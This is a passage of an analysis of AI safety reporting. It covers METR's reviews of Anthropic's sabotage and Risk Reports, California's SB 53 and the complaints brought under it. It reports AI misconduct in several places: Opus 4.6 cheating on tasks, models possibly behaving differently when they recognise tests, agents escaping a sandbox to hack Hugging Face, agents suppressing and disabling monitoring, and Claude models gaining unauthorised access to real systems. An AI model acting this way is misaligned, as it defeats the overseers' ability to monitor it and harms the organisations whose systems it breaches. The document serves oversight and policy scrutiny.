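The number of pathways fell to eight, because the report no longer treats leaks as a separate one. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic made significant use of tools that examine a model's internal workings, which it had not done in the pilot. It also had Opus 4.5 score, from 0 to 100, how far each of the simulated tasks used to train Opus 4.6 through rewards might encourage a model to seek power. No task scored above 18, but the check failed to run on a small minority. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) puts these at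 4% of the total and reports that, according to Anthropic, people had looked over them and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR recommended using several different models for such checks, ideally with people verifying the results, in case a single AI system missed something important.

METR again agreed with the overall verdict, but it was much less satisfied with the argument. It marked itself "Uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals. METR objected that Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios without studying in depth how often the model recognised them as tests or how that changed its behaviour. Opus 4.6 had also misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's assessment did not catch. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two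 models in identical ways. Cheating on a programming task is far from sabotage, but the failure to catch it suggests that the assessment could have missed other things too.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that its determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But the system card shows that three of them had at first said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could have pressured them.

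AI R&D-4 also concerns the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. If Anthropic had given more weight to the five original answers, its own policy might have required the report. Whether the report was compulsory therefore depended heavily on how the company interpreted a small staff survey. Anthropic's promise at the launch of Opus 4.5 was valuable because it committed the company to a report however it interpreted the answers.

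Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's comments and sent it back on March 3. METR then dropped two of its significant objections and six minor ones. It published reviews of both versions and recommended that readers use its review of the original.

### Is the practice worth having?

The main benefit of these reports is that they contain an argument others can challenge. A system card can list dozens of test results without showing how they support a decision that a model is safe enough. Because Anthropic wrote down the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals, METR could identify it as the weak step and explain why. Bowman said the work also exposed a problem with file permissions at Anthropic that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the pathways. He encouraged other developers to try the exercise, if only to find out which safeguards to build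 next.

The most serious objection is that Anthropic was judging itself. It chose which dangers to consider, decided whether its model had crossed the threshold, and determined what counted as "very low" risk. It also had some control over its reviewer, METR, which worked under a nondisclosure agreement. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic could veto publication. It did not use the veto, and METR reports making only one change, rewording a minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Still, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish has a reason to be tactful. METR said it wanted to limit Anthropic's future role to redactions. The companies that took part in METR's industry-wide study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), had no right to approve it.

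The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. METR wrote that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Evidence that never appeared in the report is a more serious gap. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model would probably do worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published such private information.

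Anthropic itself conceded several of these limits. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews of the pilot, though they did not accept every criticism. Anthropic also warned that models in the near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of the tests and safeguards its case relied on, and that it might have to redesign much of its approach. Arguments of this kind are easiest to make for models that are not yet capable enough to deceive the people testing them, and the argument was already harder to make for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.

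Both reports also came out too late to influence the decision to launch. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is sensible to use, but it isn't available on the day of release. Anthropic could have shared the report with METR a month before launch and published the report and METR's review with the model, although the review would then have been more cautious and a delay would have cost the company sales. Instead, Anthropic moved to periodic Risk Reports two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report.

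## January 2026: California makes release reports compulsory

SB 53, the first US law to require safety documents from frontier AI developers, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a bill in 2024 that would have made developers test some models for safety before release. OpenAI and other large technology companies fought that bill and Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 relies on developers' own frameworks and reports and doesn't prescribe any tests.

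Legislators narrowed this bill too. According to the California State Assembly analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The remaining provisions were aimed at the kind of lapse seen in 2025. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers acknowledge that the major developers publish frameworks voluntarily, but add that not every developer's reporting is "consistent and sufficient".

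### Who has to publish

The law covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a small laboratory controlled by a large company has the same duties as its parent.

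This definition rules out the defence OpenAI used in 2025, when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because other models were stronger, since SB 53 applies regardless of how a model compares with its rivals. Outsiders can see benchmark scores, but they usually can't see how much computing power a company used, and OpenAI has kept that figure secret since GPT-4. The legislature anticipated this problem and required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law applies to it.

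### What the report has to contain

Frontier developers must publish the transparency report by the day they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Every frontier developer, large or not, must include seven items: its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A reader can't learn much about the model's dangers from these items, most of which would appear on an ordinary product page.

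Large developers must add summaries of four more things:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their own framework;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
4. the other steps they took to follow the framework for this model.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, which the companies that signed the White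 House commitments in 2023 had promised to report on.

If the law had applied in March 2025, Google would have struggled to defend its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the access is primarily for developing or evaluating the model. A free release to the general public would hardly qualify for that exception, even if Google labelled it "experimental". Google would also have had to disclose on the day of release how far outsiders had been involved in testing, though not necessarily their names. Its plan to publish a full report "once per model family" would have been risky, although the developer's own framework explains how it decides when a modified model needs a new report.

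The law sets no minimum length, so it may not rule out a report as brief as Meta's card for Llama 4. If the fictional Larkfield wanted to publish as little as possible, it could follow the seven basic items with one paragraph saying that it had tested the model for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that the model stayed below both of its thresholds. The paragraph could add that an outside firm ran some of the cyberattack tests, that the company had applied its usual filters, and that its safety committee had approved the release. This would touch on all four summaries without giving any scores. A court might decide it was too thin to count as a summary, but the text of the law doesn't clearly rule it out.

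The legislature knew that good system cards, which can double as transparency reports, already went further than the law would require. Under the law, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practices, and they gain no legal protection by doing so. The longest and most informative parts of many cards therefore remain optional, as they were in 2025.

### Redactions and penalties

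When developers publish a document to comply with SB 53, they may remove what they must to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Under the Seoul commitments, companies had agreed to weigh commercial secrecy against the benefit to society. California's test is simpler and more generous to companies, because they can withhold a trade secret however useful it would be to the public.

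These rules cover only documents that developers publish to comply. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note on what it had withheld from its pilot sabotage report. SB 53 would not require a company to add such a note to a purely voluntary report today.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit a required document, report a serious incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations, so a report that is 30 days late could be one violation or, on a harsher reading, 30. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, a single maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit would probably worry it more.

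Smaller frontier developers must still publish the seven basic items and avoid misleading statements, but SB 53 itself sets no fine for breaking these rules, because its penalty clause doesn't cover them.

### Confidential reports on internal use

Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Instead, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office in writing.

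The public will not see these summaries. The Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act. From 2027 the Office will send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the law does not provide for a similar report on the internal-use assessments. A company's published framework must describe how it plans to manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, but people outside the agency cannot read what the company found.

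Some of this secrecy is justified, because a candid account of where a company's monitoring fails would help anyone who wanted to steal or misuse a model. The legislature cited public safety when it limited access. But the arrangement works only if the Office uses what it receives. The law expressly requires the Office to review developers' incident reports, but not their summaries of internal use. Anthropic publicly discusses its internal models in its Risk Reports, which goes well beyond what California requires.

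### False statements in optional documents

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, whether they appear in the transparency report or in something no law requires, such as a sabotage risk report, a blog post or an interview with the chief executive. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their framework.

The clause covers only statements about catastrophic risk, so Larkfield would not break it by falsifying its optional study of how often the model flatters users. It probably would by falsifying its sabotage report. The clause doesn't specify an audience, so it could plausibly apply to what a company tells an outside reviewer in private. A mistake like Anthropic's first answer to METR about its training methods would be lawful today only if it was immaterial, or if the statement was both made in good faith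 and reasonable in the circumstances.

One drawback is that companies take on more legal risk when they publish more. A 60-page report about sabotage makes hundreds of claims that a prosecutor could examine, compared with about four in a single paragraph. The good-faith exemption reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since even an honest company may prefer not to argue in court about what was reasonable. But readers of a large developer's voluntary report now have some assurance that they lacked in 2025, when no law of this kind penalized companies for exaggerating their safety work in such reports.

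### Why Anthropic has two policies

SB 53 binds a large developer to the framework it publishes under the law, so the legal weight of an Anthropic promise depends on whether it is in the FCF or the voluntary RSP. Anthropic said in December 2025 that the FCF covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. The FCF also sets out capability levels and describes how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic keeps the RSP for what it regards as best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" current regulation.

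If Anthropic promised in its FCF to run a certain sabotage test before each release and then skipped the test, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. If the promise appeared only in the RSP, the lapse would be an internal matter. Anthropic could withdraw the promise from either document, but SB 53 would require a public justification only for a material change to the FCF.

SB 53 still partly covers the RSP, because its ban on misleading statements applies to everything Anthropic says about managing catastrophic risk. If the company skipped a test that it had promised only in the RSP, it would probably face no penalty under SB 53 as long as it admitted this, but it could be fined if it claimed to have run the test.

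A prosecutor might argue that the law also covers the RSP. It defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the RSP fits that description about as well as the FCF does. Anthropic would presumably reply that the law requires one framework covering ten listed subjects, and that it has clearly identified which document that is. Anthropic's reading seems better, because if every voluntary policy became binding, companies would have a strong reason to stop writing ambitious ones. But separating the two documents also lets a company make firm-sounding promises without a penalty for breaking them, and a reader who sees a commitment quoted in the news has to find out which document it came from.

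### Sorting a Claude system card

Two of Anthropic's system cards from the summer of 2026 show how these obligations overlap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on July 24, covers Claude Opus 5. The second, published on September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The table sorts some of their contents by the text that calls for them.

| Material in the cards | Which text calls for it? | Reason |
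|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is now "low rather than very low" | SB 53 | The FCF covers sabotage and loss of control, and large developers must summarise the results of assessments under their framework |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: METR carried out external testing | SB 53 | The report must describe the extent of outside involvement |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: a summary of their ability to carry out cyberattacks | SB 53 | The FCF covers cyberattacks |
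| The fuller discussion of misalignment risk in the August Risk Report, to which the September card refers | RSP only | The RSP requires periodic Risk Reports |
| Comparisons between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Probably neither | A summary of the results would do |
| Opus 5: gains in mathematics, scientific reasoning and office work | Neither | These are not assessments of catastrophic risk |

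The RSP alone accounts for less of the card than one might expect. Anthropic's two policies, the RSP and the FCF, cover many of the same dangers, so a single test can serve both. Once the company has run that test under the FCF, California requires a summary regardless of what the RSP says. Most of what the RSP adds appears in the Risk Reports rather than the card.

The two texts differ more over when Anthropic has to write something. The RSP calls for a separate risk analysis only when a new model is significantly more capable, while SB 53 requires a transparency report even for a new frontier model that is weaker than the one before. Anthropic's judgment that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed, therefore matters under the RSP but not under SB 53.

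The change from "very low" to "low" is the most important item in the table. Anthropic attributed it to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. SB 53 did not specify how Anthropic should reach that verdict or respond to it. But if Anthropic made the assessment as part of its work under the FCF, the law required it to include the result in the card or elsewhere in the transparency report.

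System cards also give customers practical information that has little to do with either kind of obligation. OpenAI's February 2026 system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, explains how users can choose which websites the coding agent may visit for each project, and warns that internet access could lead to leaked credentials.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

California requires developers to publish a little about every new frontier model, whereas under the EU's Code of Practice they give a regulator much more but may publish less. A Model Report includes sample inputs and outputs, so an official in Brussels can check some of the developer's conclusions against raw material, which a Californian reading a system card can't do. But European customers might see no report at all under the Code if the developer judges a public summary unnecessary. Large developers that sell in both markets will probably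 publish one card for everyone, so Europeans will benefit from California's rule.

The EU's default threshold for computing power is a tenth of California's, so its duties can apply to models that SB 53 does not cover. They also began five months earlier, in August 2025. The EU allows some developers extra time for the full report, which California does not.

New York and Illinois have passed related laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The Next Web describes both as stricter than SB 53 and reports that OpenAI backed them. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it doesn't require developers to publish anything with models released in 2026. Stricter requirements also don't necessarily mean more public documents. The EU Code is more demanding than SB 53 in several respects, but most of the extra detail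 goes to officials.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. On February 10, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, believed OpenAI had broken the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex the week before. OpenAI had published a system card, but the group accused it of not doing what its own framework required.

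OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

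OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify it. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

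The Midas Project disputed both parts of this defence. It argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

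The argument about timing is the stronger of the two. Outsiders can't settle whether a model has long-range autonomy when its developer has no reliable test for it. But OpenAI could have corrected an unclear sentence in its framework at any time before February, and instead it explained its preferred reading in the card for the model whose safeguards depended on that reading. SB 53 would have let the company amend the framework and publish its reasons, but OpenAI said it was clarifying the text rather than changing it.

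SB 53's good-faith exemption applies to misleading statements, so it could protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied with its framework. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption. If a court found that the framework plainly required the safeguards, an honest misreading might lower the fine but would not obviously excuse the violation, so OpenAI's best defence is that it read the framework correctly.

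The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to follow a plan that it chooses and may change, and to be honest about that plan.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

The law had a more serious test in July 2026, when AI agents escaped an isolated test environment during an internal OpenAI evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. According to The Next Web's summary of Politico's reporting, the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

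The definitions help to explain how that could happen. OpenAI was testing the models rather than deploying them, so it did not have to publish a transparency report. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but most of the definition requires death, injury or the realisation of a catastrophic risk. The only other incidents that count are those in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking out of a test environment comes close to this, but a developer could dispute whether its model used deception and how much the risk had increased. Even if OpenAI had been required to report the incident, the report would have been confidential.

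On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law that it had once declined to support. It proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also called for better cybersecurity throughout development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. These proposals cover the period before release, which SB 53 mostly leaves to confidential summaries, but they would not in themselves require developers to publish anything more. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

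Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in September and then served a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. Bonta sued on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, court orders, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. The suit does not appear to seek the separate penalty under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation.

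Part of the case nevertheless concerns the kind of conduct that SB 53 was meant to prevent, since Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing. He may have chosen the older laws because they do not require him to show a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack and the safeguards it had strengthened.

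Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI. He cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI also told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the complaint uses that count. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office also complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions and that the full scope of the problem was therefore unknown. Saying less would not necessarily have kept the company out of court, though other developers may conclude that disclosure is legally dangerous.

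## February to August 2026: Anthropic's scheduled Risk Reports

Anthropic wrote its pilot sabotage report voluntarily and its report on Claude Opus 4.6 to keep a promise. No law requires reports in this form, but version 3 of the company's RSP, which took effect on February 24, 2026, requires it to publish them on a schedule as Risk Reports. The first Risk Report came out with the new policy, and the second followed on August 14.

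### What the rule requires

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication and must cover every model publicly available on that date.

The report must cover a model that Anthropic uses only internally if the company has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier Risk Report. A model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company always qualifies. Anthropic may also include other models voluntarily, for example to inform public debate.

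The report has to assess at least four dangers:

- misaligned models in high-stakes settings, such as AI companies or governments;
- automated research that speeds up technical progress dangerously fast;
- help for people with basic scientific training who want to make known types of chemical or biological weapon;
- help for well-funded teams that want to develop new ones.

For each danger, Anthropic sets out its evidence, describes its safeguards, and estimates the risk that remains. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits of its work justify that risk. It must also review noteworthy changes and lapses in its safeguards, and decisions since the last report to start using riskier models internally.

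The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the Trust only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the same risk anyway.

Two events oblige Anthropic to publish an analysis of a single model between scheduled reports:

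- **A public release:** Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- **An internal model:** Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than every model it has already analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

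The policy doesn't prescribe the contents of these analyses in the same detail. An earlier analysis in a system card also counts as public, so each time a company briefly discusses a new model in its card, it raises the level of capability at which the next model would need a separate analysis. Anthropic might therefore release five modestly improved models in a row without ever having to write one, even if the fifth is far stronger than the first.

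### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3 also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The first Roadmap's goals included "moonshot" research into protecting Anthropic's systems from theft, central records of all critical AI development, and a way of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do.

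Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its announcement of the policy, calls these targets "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic promises to grade its own progress and has to mention missed goals in each Risk Report. By April 2, it had recorded two goals as achieved. One was to launch the moonshot projects, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. The other was to complete an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were early steps that the company could complete on its own, so they are weak evidence of how it will treat a goal that turns out to be expensive. Under the policy, Anthropic commits only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't meet it.

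### When an outsider has to review the report

Anthropic must commission a full external review only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and has a "significantly redacted" public version.

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a comparable cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81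 times.

A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out so much important information that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

The policy requires a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusion. Suppose Anthropic published a report on a model that could replace its whole research staff, and omitted only a supplier's name and the price of some chips. It wouldn't need a review, because readers could still follow the argument. It also wouldn't need one if it blacked out all the results of its internal monitoring in a report on much weaker models, even though readers couldn't judge the conclusion. Anthropic would have to commission a review if it blacked out the monitoring results in the report on the powerful model.

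The rule makes sense for the first report, because the public can assess the argument. It is harder to defend for the second, which neither the public nor an independent reviewer would be able to check. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, which partly addresses this problem, but that review may be private.

Anthropic also controls both conditions, and has reworded the research threshold twice since February. The original text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, the company clarified that it meant progress in what AI systems can do. In July, it added that the threshold isn't met if progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make it dramatically faster than it would be without them. Anthropic argues that a steady trend may continue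 rather than accelerate, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The reasoning is fair, but the change also narrows the circumstances in which Anthropic has to commission a review.

The policy relies partly on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version redacts too much. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the full text. Now at least 200 people must receive it, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says that, as it grows, some information is too sensitive to share so widely. That may be true, but fewer people can now spot a misleading redaction.

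When the policy requires an external review, the reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust has to approve them. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require such a review and that it was running pilots.

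METR's reviews of both Risk Reports show how far voluntary arrangements can differ from those terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work on the August report as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

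### The February and August reports

Under the rule, Anthropic had until August 24 to publish its second report, and it published ten days early. The coverage date was July 15, 30 days before publication. The third report is due between November 14, 2026, and February 14, 2027.

In February, Anthropic concentrated on Opus 4.6 because it was the company's most capable model and the one its staff used most. It also examined Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model it ran under lighter protections against misuse for weapons. The August report is 186 pages long, up from just over 100 in February. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's implications for cybersecurity, none of the August ratings is higher than "low".

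| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main models in the misalignment section | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" |
| Misalignment or sabotage | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Worse than first reported, but no higher than low |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No increase, by ai.rud.is' count |

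The blog lists only two increases because it describes the automated research rating as unchanged at "low". But Anthropic's February summary rated that risk "very low", so the published rating rose too. A revision in between may explain the difference. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of the February report and, when it published its findings on May 8, expected Anthropic to update the public text. That section was only about five pages long, compared with 45 on sabotage.

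Anthropic made few redactions in its February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages that the reviewers could read and the public could not. The reviewers also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. The report's contents page shows that Anthropic withheld an entire appendix, including its title. Since July, the policy has required the company to disclose every redaction in the public version and to aim to give a brief reason, though it already did so in February.

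Anthropic raised the misalignment rating even though it wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A series of incidents in cybersecurity tests prompted the change. On July 30, the company had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

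Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, which the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, a month before Anthropic rated the risk from that model "very low but not negligible". The February report therefore lacked relevant evidence because Anthropic had not yet found the incident. Regular reports give the company an occasion to correct this kind of mistake, which a report tied to a single launch does not.

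The weapons rating also changed because of a late discovery. The filters that block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months for certain contractors, who held 133 million chats with the models in that time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information "that it did not have to disclose". The law probably didn't require Anthropic to disclose this lapse, but the RSP requires it to report noteworthy lapses in its safeguards, so leaving this one out would arguably have broken the company's own policy.

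### The unreleased Model 2

The August report also revealed a model that Anthropic did not plan to release. Anthropic called it "Model 2" and judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, though weaker in some areas. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not broadly slowing development.

Whether the policy required Anthropic to include Model 2 depends on which model it is compared with. A model only slightly better than Mythos 5 would probably not have triggered a separate analysis if Anthropic had already analysed the risks of Mythos 5 publicly. But for scheduled reports, the comparison is with models in an earlier Risk Report, and the only earlier report focused on Opus 4.6. Model 2 could easily pose significantly greater risks than Opus 4.6, and if it did, Anthropic had to include it.

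Public information about the models Anthropic uses internally is one of the most useful features of the reports. Under SB 53, California receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential. Without the Risk Report, outsiders might not have known that Anthropic had a better model than the ones it sold.

### A review by Claude

Anthropic also published a review of its misalignment assessment written by Claude. According to The Next Web, Anthropic let a copy of Mythos 5 read company code, documents and staff Slack messages, and asked it to check the draft for misstatements, omissions and excessive redactions. The review took 24 minutes. Claude began by noting its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models.

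The conflict is serious because Mythos 5 was one of the two models the assessment focused on. If it had hidden goals, it would have a reason to approve a report that missed them. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the company must consider whether they have manipulated the evidence.

The exercise can still be useful, because Mythos 5 could search far more of Anthropic's records than Jurkovic and colleagues, who had only the report to work from. If it flags a Slack message that contradicts the draft, an employee can read the message and check whether the criticism is correct. Its criticisms are therefore much more useful than its reassurances, which are harder to verify. The RSP calls for internal feedback on each report but doesn't require Anthropic to get it from an AI model or publish the result, so this part of the report was optional.

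### Full documents for a model few could use

In April, between the two Risk Reports, Anthropic published a system card and a separate risk analysis for Claude Mythos Preview. It called the model its most capable to date but did not release it generally. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing and later extended the programme to about 150 more.

SB 53 probably required part of the system card, because the law's definition of deployment makes no exception for releases to a small number of customers. Anthropic had to publish a transparency report if the model exceeded the law's threshold for computing power and the Glasswing organisations were using it for their own work rather than mainly testing it.

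Much of the card went beyond catastrophic risk. For example, it included findings from Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its account of those findings and removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview.

In the risk analysis, Anthropic rated the danger from misalignment as very low, but higher than for previous models. It described the document as part of its implementation of version 3 of the RSP, not as a voluntary extra. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect five days before the model's system card appeared. Anthropic refined its rule on separate analyses in May, so the current wording doesn't establish what it had to do in April. Under that wording, the duty on release applies only when Anthropic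 "publicly" deploys a model, and Anthropic could argue that a programme for selected partners doesn't count. It would then have to produce an analysis only if the duty for internal models applied.

### A promise to report in place of a promise to stop

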